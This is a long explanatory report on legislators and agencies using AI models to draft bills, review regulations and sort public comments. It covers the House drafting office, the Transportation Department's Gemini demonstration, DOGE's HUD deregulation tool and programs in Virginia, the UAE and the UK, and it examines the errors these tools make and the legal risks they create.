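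Someone still has to check that the text is current. In the test by Virgolin and colleagues, GPT-5.5's retrieval system searched the AI Act as adopted in 2024. The answer key follows the law as of May 1, 2026, so the same system would still score 89 percent today, even though it would give the old dates for the high-risk rules. For RAISE, a user needs the amended Article 44-B of the General Business Law, not the bill that Hochul signed in December 2025, which is also an official document but predates the amendments.

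Even with the right text, the best systems left out a required point in about one in ten answers, and they did so more often on questions the researchers rated hard. Some of the facts a user needs also aren't in the statute. For example, whether a company is a large frontier developer depends on its affiliates' revenue, and whether a hiring tool complies depends on how someone built and tested it.

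Austria's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator, RTR, runs a public chatbot on the AI Act. It uses retrieval and Mistral Small 3, a close relative of the model that misclassified most minimal-risk systems. RTR's *AI Act Chatbot* describes the answers as initial assistance with no legal consequences. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) used a model to propose entries for a dataset intended for publication. The researchers checked every provision against the primary source and confirmed or corrected each field before accepting it.

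## What goes wrong when a model drafts a bill?

A chatbot can give a legislator a bill in seconds, with a title, definitions and numbered sections, but the text may contain mistakes. It also settles questions the legislator may never have considered, such as who qualifies for a benefit and which existing laws have to change. One person who has advised the US House's drafting office said its lawyers now take longer to fix such bills than to write them from scratch. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and official testimony, which can show what goes wrong but not how often.

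### From an idea to bill text

Suppose a member of Congress wants to help people protect their homes from flooding and asks a model to draft a bill that gives them $1,000 each.

Before drafting a bill, lawyers in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel ask what problem it should solve and whether solving it takes a new law, since an existing statute may already do the job. Here, section 1366 of the National Flood Insurance Act of 1968 partly does, by funding grants to states and communities for flood protection. A lawyer would ask whether the member thinks that program is too small or whether it misses the people she has in mind, because the two answers lead to different bills. A chatbot asked for a bill will usually write one without asking these questions first.

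The lawyer would also ask what "gives them $1,000" means. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, told Politico that AI has trouble deciding whether money should be a "tax credit, tax deduction, tax exclusion or a grant", according to The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*. The four have very different effects on a household that spends $1,000 on flood protection:

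| Instrument | Household in the 22 percent tax bracket | Household that owes no income tax |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 deduction | Pays $220 less tax | Gets nothing |
| $1,000 credit | Pays $1,000 less tax | Gets nothing, unless the credit is refundable |
| $1,000 exclusion | Saves $220 in tax on a $1,000 payment from someone else, such as a state rebate | Gets nothing |
| $1,000 grant | Gets $1,000 | Gets $1,000 |

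A grant also needs an agency to run it and an appropriation to pay for it. Current models can explain all of this when asked, but a member who asks only for a bill may get one of the four without learning that there was a choice.

The choice of instrument can also affect how many votes a bill needs. The Senate can pass some budget bills by simple majority, but under its Byrd Rule each provision must have a budgetary impact. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, released a $1.6 trillion plan that it had prepared with the "Byrd Bot", an AI tool it built to generate text that complies with the rule (Bloomberg Government, *House Conservatives Use 'Byrd Bot' AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan*, 2026). That is a narrower job than choosing the right instrument, because the tool's users already know which constraint they have to meet.

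A model can also get definitions wrong. Someone who works with the House office gave Politico the example of a federal program for "states". If the bill defines the word as just the 50 states, the program may leave out Washington, DC and tribal nations. A proofreader would probably miss this, since the definition looks careful and there really are 50 states. A definition can also conflict with the statute that the bill amends. When a bill adds text to an existing statute, that statute's definitions apply to the new text. If the statute already counts DC as a state and the model adds a narrower definition, the same word will mean two things in one law.

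Some drafting flaws matter less. A model imitating ordinary English could easily write "Drivers may not run red lights", which arguably applies only when several drivers run several lights. The office prefers the singular to avoid that reading, but a default rule in the US Code normally rules it out anyway.

The bill then has to fit into existing law, either as a freestanding statute or an amendment to an existing one. An amendment picks up the old statute's definitions and enforcement provisions, which may be what the member wants or may defeat the bill's purpose. To decide, the drafter needs the statute in its current form. The government doesn't update the original printed laws when Congress amends them, so the House office maintains updated compilations. A model that retrieves the National Flood Insurance Act as Congress passed it in 1968 will miss the grant program in section 1366, which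 Congress added in 1994.

Drafters can try to override every conflicting law at once with the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law", but Killion warns that its meaning depends on the context. The House office discourages statements of purpose that only summarize the bill, because readers may find unintended meaning in any difference between the summary and the operative text.

Some legislators use AI to check a draft against existing law. Hult (2026), in *Artificial intelligence crept into lawmaking in 2026, prompting excitement — and concern*, interviewed several in South Dakota. Representative Kent Roe runs all his drafts through Grok, xAI's chatbot. He helped a colleague, John Hughes, rework a bill on a new class of taxable property to fit the state's tax system. Hughes, a lawyer who doesn't specialize in property tax, told a committee he was "astounded" by the result, though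 the committee rejected the bill that morning. John McCullough, whose office reviews every bill in the state, isn't convinced that any AI tool can reliably analyze conflicts with existing law.

Roe's safeguard is to ask a model the same question ten times and trust an answer it gives about nine times. But if the model doesn't have a statute that conflicts with the bill, it will probably miss the conflict all ten times.

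Models can also get citations wrong. McCullough asked an AI tool about an obscure legislative issue, and it cited a South Dakota law that doesn't exist. When he pointed this out, the tool attributed the law to North Dakota, which doesn't have it either. A wrong citation in an amending instruction can change what the bill does, because the citation identifies the text to alter. If a bill strikes "$500" from section 12 when the figure is in section 21, the amendment may do nothing, or it may remove a different $500. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist who has worked with the House office, told Politico that wrong references were a sure way of "introducing thousands of bugs into our legal system".

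A model could easily make this kind of mistake in the flood bill. The grant program appears in the US Code as section 4104c of title 42, and a model may well have seen that number more often than the one in the 1968 act. But Congress hasn't enacted title 42 as law, so the bill has to amend section 1366 of the act. When Claude Opus 5 got a citation wrong in the formatting test by Dahl and Martínez, correcting it took an average of 21 single-character edits. Many of those edits probably wouldn't matter in a bill, but one wrong character can make an amendment change the wrong paragraph.

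The remaining decisions concern dates, money and enforcement. None of the officials' examples in The Next Web's account involves these, so it is less clear how often models get them wrong, but the conventions are easy to miss. When a bill amends a statute, the effective date belongs outside the quotation marks around the new text and should refer to "the amendments made by this section". If a model put "This section takes effect on January 1, 2028" inside the quotation marks, that sentence would become part of section 1366 and seem to postpone a grant program that has existed since the 1990s.

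The stock phrase for authorizing money is "such sums as may be necessary". The office calls it superfluous without specific years, because any provision that requires government action already implies an unlimited authorization. The purpose of an explicit authorization is to set a limit, so a member who wanted to cap the program's cost wouldn't get a cap from the stock phrase. She would also have to decide what happens if a homeowner takes the money and never does the work, because a one-sentence request doesn't cover that.

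Having a model proofread the draft may help, but it can also raise false alarms. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used a model to look for defects in Greek legislation. After inspecting its output, the researchers expected it to mistake some delayed effective dates for contradictions and to miss circular references between two documents. Legal experts had not yet measured how often it makes either error.

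### The House drafting office's experience

In August 2026 Politico's Owen Dahlkamp reported that AI-written bills were straining the House drafting office. He interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. Congressional staff and outside groups were sending it bills written with Claude and ChatGPT, and four House staffers involved in drafting said that using AI was becoming routine. One staffer called it "absolutely terrifying". One unnamed person said that repairing the bills takes longer than starting over. The Next Web describes this person as an adviser to the office, while Gizmodo's *AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress* describes them as a staffer.

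These people are well placed to know, but Politico didn't report how many drafts they had seen, how often the drafts contained errors, or how long the repairs took. The office may also have a skewed view of AI drafts. One staffer said that people who use AI tend not to talk about it, so the lawyers will mostly recognize the bad drafts and mistake the good ones for competent staff work. Politico also reported that no bill voted on in either chamber had been found to be entirely AI-written. That is only mildly reassuring, because a bill with a single AI-written section wouldn't count.

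Burke, who now heads the office, declined to comment for the article. But he had told Congress in March 2026 that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term, according to The Next Web. In his testimony a year earlier, he said little about AI except that the office was working with others to understand it.

The 72 percent rise in requests that Politico cited is poor evidence of a lasting surge in AI-written bills. It comes from the 2025 testimony, in which Burke compared the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, when the office received 5,623 requests, with the same period two years earlier, when it received 3,271. The Next Web found a longer comparison in the March 2026 testimony, which gave 23,239 requests in the first 13 months, against 21,979 in the previous Congress, a rise of 5.7 percent. Subtracting the first 60 days from both totals leaves 17,616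 requests against 18,708. If the two sets of figures count requests the same way, demand after the first 60 days was about 6 percent lower than in the previous Congress.

The number of requests doesn't show how long each one takes, however. If a fifth of requests came with AI drafts and took 50 percent longer than usual, the workload would rise by 10 percent with no increase in requests. Other pressures are unrelated to AI. *BPCA FY27 Leg Branch House Appropriations Requests*, from BPC Action, the advocacy arm of the Bipartisan Policy Center, notes that the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision requires Congress to be more explicit when it gives agencies authority. More explicit bills presumably take longer to write.

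The office was already stretched. In 2023 and 2024 it prepared nearly 52,000 bills and amendments, or about 760 for each of the 68 attorneys it had in 2024. It had 78 attorneys in 2025, but many are new. Average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025, and the share with at least 30 years of service fell from 19 to 9 percent. Burke described a "training bottleneck", in which the attorneys who know an area of law best also have to teach it to newcomers. Finding the flaw in a plausible draft probably takes more experience than writing from clear instructions, so AI drafts may take up the time of the most experienced attorneys, who have the least time to spare.

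Charlotte Lee, who helped design the office's software for showing how a bill would change existing law, told Politico that the office's lawyers can't use commercial AI, while the members and interest groups who send them drafts can. A group of the office's staff is evaluating Microsoft Copilot for work such as legal research.

By 2024, people in the House already disagreed about who should decide whether to use AI to draft legislation. The Washington Times (2024) described a hearing at which a House official said that legal counsel were concerned about using AI to draft legislative language. Representative Griffith replied that this was "up for the member to decide".

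### The George Mason experiment

*Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2025) describes an experiment in which George Mason University's Baroni Center for Government Contracting tried two models on a real and very complicated bill. Despite the paper's title, the experiment mostly tested the models' analysis of a bill that people had already written. The center's *Goal of the FoRGED Act Collaboration Website* (2025) also describes the aim as analyzing and interpreting bills.

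The bill was the FoRGED Act, Senator Roger Wicker's proposal to overhaul how the Defense Department buys things, which would repeal 283 existing provisions. Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick used a spreadsheet to generate ten questions about each repeal and four about each of 30 recommendations, 2,950 prompts in all. They put questions to ChatGPT and Grok, and preferred Grok 3 partly because it was much faster. They call this "training" the models, but the process they describe is sending prompts. Their sample prompt asks for the potential positive effects of one section in under 500 words. Other parts of the analysis covered unintended consequences and likely opponents.

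A panel including a former general counsel and current staff members of the Senate Armed Services Committee then reviewed the results. The panel found a serious mistake in the analysis of Title IV, "Promotion of Competition in the Defense Industrial Base". The AI analysis incorrectly stated that this part of the bill would increase scrutiny of mergers and acquisitions, a mistake someone might also make by guessing from the heading.

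Panelists also thought that the analysis missed the point of the bill's budget provisions, which was to let the department move money faster. One objected that it relied on press releases, which are almost always one-sided. Another couldn't tell from the analysis whether the language on buying commercial products would definitively change the law. This gap is worrying because a drafter has to answer the same question about every sentence. Panelists did like the short descriptions of what each part would do, and one said that getting background research in minutes would have saved a lot of time on a recent study.

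The paper doesn't give scores, a count of errors or a comparison with a human analyst, so it can't show how reliable the models were. Its remark that AI "might excel at technical drafting" is a guess. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting*, a summary from March 2026, calls the results "promising". It also says the AI explored how the bill might affect deterrence against China, but the paper says only that the models could do this.

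A proper test of drafting would give lawyers and models the same policy instructions, then have other lawyers grade the bills without knowing who or what wrote them. Researchers could adapt the design of *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which gave models changes to Romanian law and asked them to write the official memorandum justifying each one. Another model then compared the results with the real memoranda, including the facts and legal references. To test drafting, researchers could instead give a model the memorandum and ask it to write the amendment. Lawyers would still need to grade the results, because two amendments can look nearly identical but have different effects.

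### The first AI-written measures

McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that in January 2023 Representative Ted Lieu introduced what he called the first federal legislation written by AI. ChatGPT wrote the resolution, which supported Congress focusing on AI. Such a resolution is about the easiest thing to draft, since it only expresses an opinion and doesn't amend any statute or impose any penalty. The same month, Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold filed a bill to regulate generative AI that he had drafted with ChatGPT's help, as its title stated.

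Later that year, the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, went further and passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. It stopped the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. The councilman who proposed it didn't tell his colleagues about ChatGPT's role until after they had voted. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, describe a Brazilian municipality's measure as the first known AI-written law, and point out that a single legislator or assistant can use AI this way without any change in the legislature's rules. The Porto Alegre case shows that legislators can pass a measure without knowing that AI wrote it, but a short local ordinance is weak evidence of how a model would handle the US tax code.

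### Why legislators use it anyway

Sanders and Schneier argue that state legislatures may need drafting help more than Congress does because their staffs are much smaller. South Dakota's legislative staff is the smallest of any state, and its senators have no full-time staff. One of them, Amber Hulse, uses AI for almost everything, including writing legislation, according to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Irwin (2026) found Kansas lawmakers in both parties using chatbots with no restrictions, including one who had used AI to help write his remarks for a committee meeting about AI.

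In surveys by the National Conference of State Legislatures, the share of legislative staff who said they used AI rose from 20 percent in 2024 to 44 percent in 2025, according to McNally's *A State of the Art Welcome*. The organization's Will Clark thinks the real share is higher, because some people won't admit to using it. The share of offices with a formal AI policy rose only from 20 to 23.5 percent.

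The 44 percent covers much more than drafting. In the National Conference of State Legislatures' *2024 NCSL Legislative AI Use Survey* (2024), the tools included transcription and grammar software, and staff reported using ChatGPT for citations, writing, talking points and bill report summaries. A chatbot working from memory is a poor source of citations, and correcting a letter's grammar is much safer, but the survey counts both as use.

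Some of the best examples involve research before drafting. Hulse had two days to find out which states require people to contact the authorities when someone threatens suicide. She used AI summaries to work out where to look, and a colleague used her findings to amend his bill. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative, used AI to examine how other states protect the data they hold and found a California law. She then contacted the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and introduced a bill based on it. In both cases the model was used to find places to look, and a person could open the statutes it found. Hulse would still have needed another source to be sure that no state was missing.

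The danger also depends on the checks a draft goes through afterward. In South Dakota, the legislature's legal staff must review every bill before it joins the session's list. Legislators there told Hult that this review and the several votes a bill needs would weed out errors. Congress offers less protection, because members don't have to use the House office and can ask it to format a bill without legal review. Priestley told McQue that policy staff worry about lobbyists giving a committee AI-written text that no lawyer has read, although she didn't know of any case of this.

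House guidance allows using AI to help write a bill but forbids using it to finalize legislation. Most staffers the Post interviewed said they didn't know the rules, and no one could name a case of formal discipline for breaking them. One Republican aide said he uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. Whether that breaks the rule depends on how thoroughly he revises them, which the House has no obvious way to check.

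### Were outside drafts any better before AI?

Defenders of AI drafting often point out that non-experts were already writing bills. Law professor Ryan Calo told McQue that "a lot of legislation is written by 20 year old interns" and that AI might improve on some of them. Lobbyists also wrote bill text long before chatbots, and Sanders and Schneier cite research on state bills that borrowed text from lobbyists or other states. R. Shawn Tornow, a former South Dakota legislator who testified in March 2026 against bills he considered badly written, told Hult that the problem predates AI.

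Congress has also lost some of its own expertise. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes this loss in tax law. Ward Hussey was the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period. He and a colleague wrote the text of a tax bill only after members had discussed it as a set of policies and he had questioned the staff about their choices and the alternatives. In the mid-1990s, the House's tax-writing committee began requiring legislative language before it considered a bill. More people became involved in the drafting, and text could be written before anyone had worked out the policy.

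This history makes it hard to blame AI for bad drafts in general. When Burke complained in March that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review and revise, he included text written by humans as well as by computers. Showing that AI has made things worse would require comparing AI drafts with the ones that interns and lobbyists used to send, which Politico's interviews don't do.

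But AI drafts may cause more trouble than human ones. People can produce many more of them, and the drafting office can't add experienced lawyers at the same rate. Bad AI drafts are also often harder to spot than bad human ones, because they have the numbering and vocabulary of a statute even when they make no sense. And if an intern wrote a confusing clause, the lawyer can call and ask what it is supposed to do, but a staffer who pasted in a chatbot's text may not know.

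Calo also worries that models trained on existing laws will encourage legislators to copy past practice instead of improving on it. TaxProf Blog is more optimistic and treats the current problems as a matter of workflow. Before using a model to draft anything, a member could use it to generate the kind of questions about the policy that Hussey would have asked her. For the flood bill, these could include whether renters qualify, whether the $1,000 should reach people who owe no tax, and why the existing grants aren't enough. Her answers would be more useful to the House's lawyers than a finished-looking bill, and the lawyers could then look up the current text of section 1366 themselves.

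## What happened when governments used models to write or review regulations?

The US Transportation Department has reportedly used AI to draft an aviation rule, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has used it to mark existing rules for deletion. Officials have talked at length about the time such tools could save but have said very little about how often they are wrong. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with staff, leaked or released documents, and company statements. The clearest test against officials' own work was a British one that covered sorting public comments rather than writing rules.

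### Drafting transportation rules with Gemini

In December 2025, more than 100 Transportation Department employees, including senior lawyers and rule writers, watched a demonstration of the department's version of Google's Gemini. ProPublica reported on the demonstration in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six employees. The presenter asked the audience for a topic, typed in keywords, and got back something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document that opens a proposed rule to public comment. One employee recalled that the document seemed to be missing the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of federal agencies' rules.

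The missing text is the part of a notice that binds people. The rest, called the preamble, explains why the agency wants the rule and what evidence it has. The missing text is weak evidence about what Gemini can do, because the presenter gave it only keywords. A rule writer could have supplied the statute and asked for the missing part. The presenter's attitude to the preamble is more worrying, because courts look there for the agency's reasons, and one employee remembered him calling most of it "word salad".

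The presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. He seemed unconcerned about hallucinations because staff would correct them, and one employee concluded that their future job would be "to proofread this machine product". At a meeting the next month, according to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ. We want good enough." He said getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes, and he wanted rules to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

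The case for speed is stronger than that remark suggests. Complex rules can take years to write, and if a new safety requirement would prevent ten deaths a year, each year of delay means ten more deaths. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys. Some of its rules are fairly narrow. In August 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is part of the department, proposed to stop requiring one type of medical certificate for military pilot trainees, according to the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*. "Good enough" may be a reasonable standard for a rule like that. But the notes ProPublica quoted don't limit that standard to minor rules, and the department also regulates gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals.

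The 30-day target also covers only the first stage. The White House review, the public comment period and the second review come afterward. If those later steps take a year, cutting drafting from six months to one shortens the whole process from 18 months to 13.

Several employees were deeply skeptical, saying that rule writing takes knowledge of the subject, the statutes, the existing rules and the case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to "having a high school intern that's doing your rulemaking". As far as Horton knew, the plan didn't exist yet when he left in August 2025, so he was judging the idea rather than the tool's output. ProPublica didn't report an error rate from either side.

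The plan as described still has people choosing the topic and editing the draft, though how much they would decide depends on how much time they get. Some critics have claimed more than the reporting supports. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* argues that officials want models to make the decisions while humans merely monitor "AI-to-AI interactions", but that phrase came from a different department official, speaking about AI adoption in general at a technology conference.

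It is unclear how far the plan has gone since then. An employee told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an FAA rule, which was unpublished at the time. The FAA's list of its proposals from July to September 2026 includes titles and dates but not how the proposals were drafted, so readers can't tell whether that rule is among them. The department has disclosed a more modest use. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reported in August that the department was using AI to sort public comments and detect whether they were favorable. Zerzan had called the department the "point of the spear" for AI rule writing, but two senior technology officials in the administration doubted this, and one told ProPublica it was "very much a marketing thing".

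### Marking housing rules for deletion

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group first led by Elon Musk, wanted to eliminate half of all federal regulations. In July 2025 The Washington Post obtained slides about DOGE's "AI Deregulation Decision Tool". Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool* reports that, according to the slides, the tool had found that 100,000 of more than 200,000 regulations "can be deleted", and agencies had until September 1 to finish their own lists. This result deserves some suspicion because it matches DOGE's target so closely, and whoever sets the criteria can make the list longer or shorter.

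The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) was an early user of AI to review regulations. Christopher Sweet, a DOGE member who had recently been a third-year college student, developed a tool called SweetREX at HUD. He told colleagues that it ran mainly on Gemini, according to WIRED's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX*. Press accounts also use another name, and it isn't clear whether both names refer to the same software. Democracy Forward, a legal group, obtained records from HUD and describes them in *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions*. They include an email about spreadsheets of proposed deletions that HUD sent to its staff in mid-2025. The group infers that a tool with one of these names produced the spreadsheets, but can't say which.

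FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* describes how SweetREX was supposed to work, based on the released slides. The tool would analyze every HUD regulation and recommend keeping it, deleting it or deleting part of it. Attorneys would review the suggestions, and agency staff would make the final decision. The stated goal was to remove possible overreach and unnecessary burdens "beyond what Congress has legislated". The instructions treated the proposed deletions as "the default case", and an employee who disagreed with one had to write the reason in the spreadsheet.

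This default makes errors more likely to get through, because agreeing with a deletion takes no work, while objecting requires looking up the law and writing an explanation. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Speakers at an event covered by Newhouse (2025) worried that officials would rely on an answer because it sounded confident. HUD also had fewer people to check for errors. By June 2025, its legal office had lost 39 percent of its staff, including many managing attorneys, according to the Revolving Door Project's *DOGE* (2026).

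The tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks, or more than 100 per working day, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which summarized the Post's reporting. One HUD employee said the tool made several errors, including claims that the people who wrote the regulations had misunderstood the law, when the tool had misread it. One employee's account can't establish an error rate, but even a 5 percent rate would mean mistakes in about 54 sections.

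DOGE's figures for time saved are estimates, and at least one is hard to believe. According to the slides, people needed about 36 hours to review 100,000 public comments, and SweetREX would cut this to 2.4 hours. The figure for human reviewers works out to 1.3 seconds per comment. Many comments are copies of the same letter, so reviewers don't have to read every one from scratch. Still, a former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that the process often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to finish quickly. If review really takes weeks, AI could save more time than DOGE claimed, but the error suggests that whoever wrote the slides didn't know how the work is done.

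Nobody outside the government seems to know whether HUD wrote or rescinded any rule because of SweetREX. A person familiar with the records told FedScoop that neither the records nor the Federal Register shows whether it did. WIRED reported in July 2026 that HUD had withheld more than 100 documents about its use of AI, some of them labeled as prompts or "deliberative AI input". Mark Fagan of the Harvard Kennedy School told the magazine that disclosing AI use is good practice, but that he wouldn't disclose a Google search he ran while thinking about a policy. That comparison is fair for background research, but it works less well when the software recommends which rules to delete, because the wording of the prompt can determine the answer. An instruction to find overreach will probably turn up more of it than one to check whether there is any.

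The approach has spread anyway. Scott Langmack, who worked with Sweet at HUD, now lists himself as executive director of deregulation AI at the White House budget office. Records obtained by Democracy Forward confirm that the Department of Veterans Affairs used AI to repeal guidance documents. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) notes that the Treasury Department has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents.

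### How the wrong rule gets cut

Suppose a housing statute says that the Secretary "shall by regulation set standards for smoke alarms in subsidized apartments", and HUD's rule requires an alarm on every floor. Congress ordered HUD to set a standard and left the details to the department. A model that compares the two texts may still flag the rule for deletion as going beyond what Congress wrote, because the statute doesn't mention floors. But HUD would break the law if it deleted the rule without replacing it.

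The model can also misclassify a mandatory rule as optional if it reads only the law that the rule cites as its authority. That law may say only that the Secretary "may" act, while a later law says that she "shall". It might also mistake a necessary definition for an unnecessary one. Even if no statute requires HUD to define "household" in its regulations, a mandatory rule elsewhere may depend on the definition, so deleting it could change who gets help with the rent.

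The HUD tool's most consequential output, a finding that no statute requires a rule, is also the hardest to verify. As with a "no" in a fifty-state survey, only a complete search can confirm it. Ascher similarly argues that a lawyer can check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one case, but would struggle to check that it is consistent with every relevant precedent.

A rule can also be lawful without being required, as when a statute says that HUD "may" set standards for elevators. Whether to keep such a rule is a policy choice. DOGE's slides told staff to judge compliance partly by *Loper Bright*, the 2024 decision in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The decision doesn't list which rules are now invalid, and the former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that it describes only vaguely how Congress can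 delegate authority. The former employee thought a model couldn't make reasoned judgments about this. That may be too pessimistic about current models, which can analyze a statute in detail when they have its text. But experienced judges disagree about these questions, so a one-word recommendation to delete isn't a good way to report the answer.

Supporters have a point about scale, since nobody can read 200,000 regulations closely. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* argues that AI is well suited to finding duplication and departures from statutes so that staff know where to focus. The National Academy of Public Administration also sees potential in tagging rules by meaning to help agencies spot overlaps. If staff use the output to decide which rules to read, a wrongly flagged rule wastes an hour of a lawyer's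 time, but if deletion is the default, people can lose a rule they depend on.

### Virginia's review

In July 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin ordered Virginia's agencies to use software from Vulcan Technologies, a start-up founded that year, to help cut the state's regulation by a third. The software scans regulations and guidance documents for text that the state could streamline. According to McQue, the company says its product combines federal, state and local laws, regulations and court decisions, and can propose new wording with citations.

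A one-third reduction would not show that the software works. Virginia had met an earlier goal of cutting requirements by 25 percent before Youngkin gave the order, so people had done most of the cutting without the software. The number of requirements removed also doesn't show whether they were the right ones, since an agency could reach the target faster by deleting rules that a statute requires. To measure accuracy, the state would need lawyers to review a random sample of the sections the software flagged and another of the sections it left alone, without knowing which were which.

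McQue wrote that, according to Vulcan, the US Department of Education and a deregulation group in South Carolina also use its tools. A commenter who signed as Vulcan's chief executive, Tanner Jones, denied working with either one but didn't dispute the account of Virginia.

### Programs abroad

In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which is supposed to use AI to help write and update laws. The plan is to link federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services, so that officials can track a law's effects and the system can suggest amendments. At the launch, the government forecast that this could make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster, but the forecast did not cover accuracy. The elected and appointed members of the country's Federal National Council have only an advisory role in lawmaking, so an error would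 face fewer independent checks than in the US Congress.

The UK government has used language models for easier tasks than writing regulations. Its "Humphrey" tools for civil servants include Parlex, which searches parliamentary debates; Lex, which helps officials research the law; and Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations by theme. In 2025 the Scottish Government used Consult for a consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The model proposed themes, officials corrected them, and the model then assigned each response to a theme. Because this was the tool's first live consultation, officials also reviewed every response themselves. The UK government reported that their results were nearly identical to the model's.

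This is a real comparison, although the government was evaluating its own tool. As with France's LLaMandement, the model had a narrow job that officials already knew how to do, so they could judge how well it did. The result doesn't show that a model could write the rules on lip fillers, or that Consult would find the one response with a decisive legal objection. Two sets of results can match closely overall and still differ on a single important response.

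### When a mistake can overturn a rule

That one letter matters in the United States because agencies have to respond to every significant comment. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a model to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to Lee. But whether a comment is significant depends on its argument. Ten thousand identical letters may need only one reply, while a single letter from an engineer who shows that a required valve fails in cold weather needs its own. A tool could correctly label all of these letters "opposed" without helping the agency find the engineer's. If the comments raise 40 significant issues and a model's summary covers 95 percent of them, an agency that relies on it will leave two unanswered, and either could be grounds for a lawsuit.

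These duties also apply when an agency repeals a rule. It normally has to propose the repeal, take comments and give reasons. In 1981 the Transportation Department's traffic safety agency repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal two years later in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, partly because the agency hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. An agency also loses in court if its explanation contradicts the evidence or if it relied on factors that Congress didn't intend it to consider.

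Judges generally consider only the reasons an agency gave when it acted, so a model's misreading of a statute is especially damaging. In the smoke alarm example, HUD might have had a good argument that a cheaper standard would protect tenants just as well. But if HUD instead claims in its notice that Congress never authorized the rule, and a court finds that Congress did, the repeal will usually fail, even if HUD offers the better argument in court.

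Small errors don't always invalidate a rule, because the law requires courts to disregard mistakes that did no harm. A court probably wouldn't reject a rule over a wrong page number, but it might over an invented study behind the rule's cost estimate. Americans for Prosperity Foundation supports using AI but thinks a court could reject an error-filled rule even if the errors are minor and easy to correct.

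*FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem in Notice & Comment, argues that using AI could make a rule unlawful even when its explanation contains no errors. An agency can't see which factors influenced a commercial model's output, so it can't rule out an improper one. Goodwin and Salem want the government to negotiate for information about how such models are trained, but its usual fast-track procedure for buying commercial products makes this difficult.

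Nobody can inspect an official's brain either, which weakens this argument. As Goodwin and Salem acknowledge, courts are reluctant to probe officials' minds and instead look at how the agency reached its decision. If an official reads the statute, checks the evidence and can defend the conclusion herself, it shouldn't matter much that a model suggested it. The objection is stronger against the process at HUD, where the model's recommendation stood unless someone wrote down a reason to reject it. If nobody did, the model's reasons may be the only ones there are. Bridget Dooling, an administrative law professor quoted by Ascher, warns that people who skip the writing can easily skip the thinking too.

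No US law requires the government to disclose its use of AI, according to WIRED, so someone challenging a regulation may never learn that the agency used it. The challenger doesn't need to know, because a false claim about a statute is equally open to challenge whether a model or a lawyer wrote it.

Officials could reasonably accept some of this risk in return for speed. Suppose AI saves six months on a rule, and losing in court delays the rule by two years. The agency then saves time on average unless AI raises its chance of losing by more than 25 percentage points. That margin is large, and for a minor rule it may be enough to justify using AI. For a rule on pipelines, the agency also has to consider the danger to people living near one while a faulty rule is in force. In either case, the agency needs to know how often its tool is wrong before it can estimate the added risk.

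## How do errors pass into policy debate?

AI errors enter policy debate when everyone who repeats them assumes that someone else has checked the bill, study or testimony behind them. The best-documented cases are government papers with invented references, including a South African policy that the national Cabinet approved before journalists looked up its sources. People also distort claims without AI's help, as they did in news coverage of AI-written bills in Congress. Most of the evidence comes from news reports and official statements, and none of it shows that an AI error changed a legislature's vote or became law.

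### From a chatbot to the hearing room

Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff, told the Washington Examiner that staff use chatbots much as they would use an intern. Some had told her that they use the tools to summarize reports, turn bills into talking points, or pull the main points out of witnesses' written testimony. In 2024 John Clocker, a House administrator, told the Committee on House Administration that offices used ChatGPT most often for first drafts, including testimony and questions for witnesses. A Republican aide's subcommittee has also used AI to suggest witnesses, according to the Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

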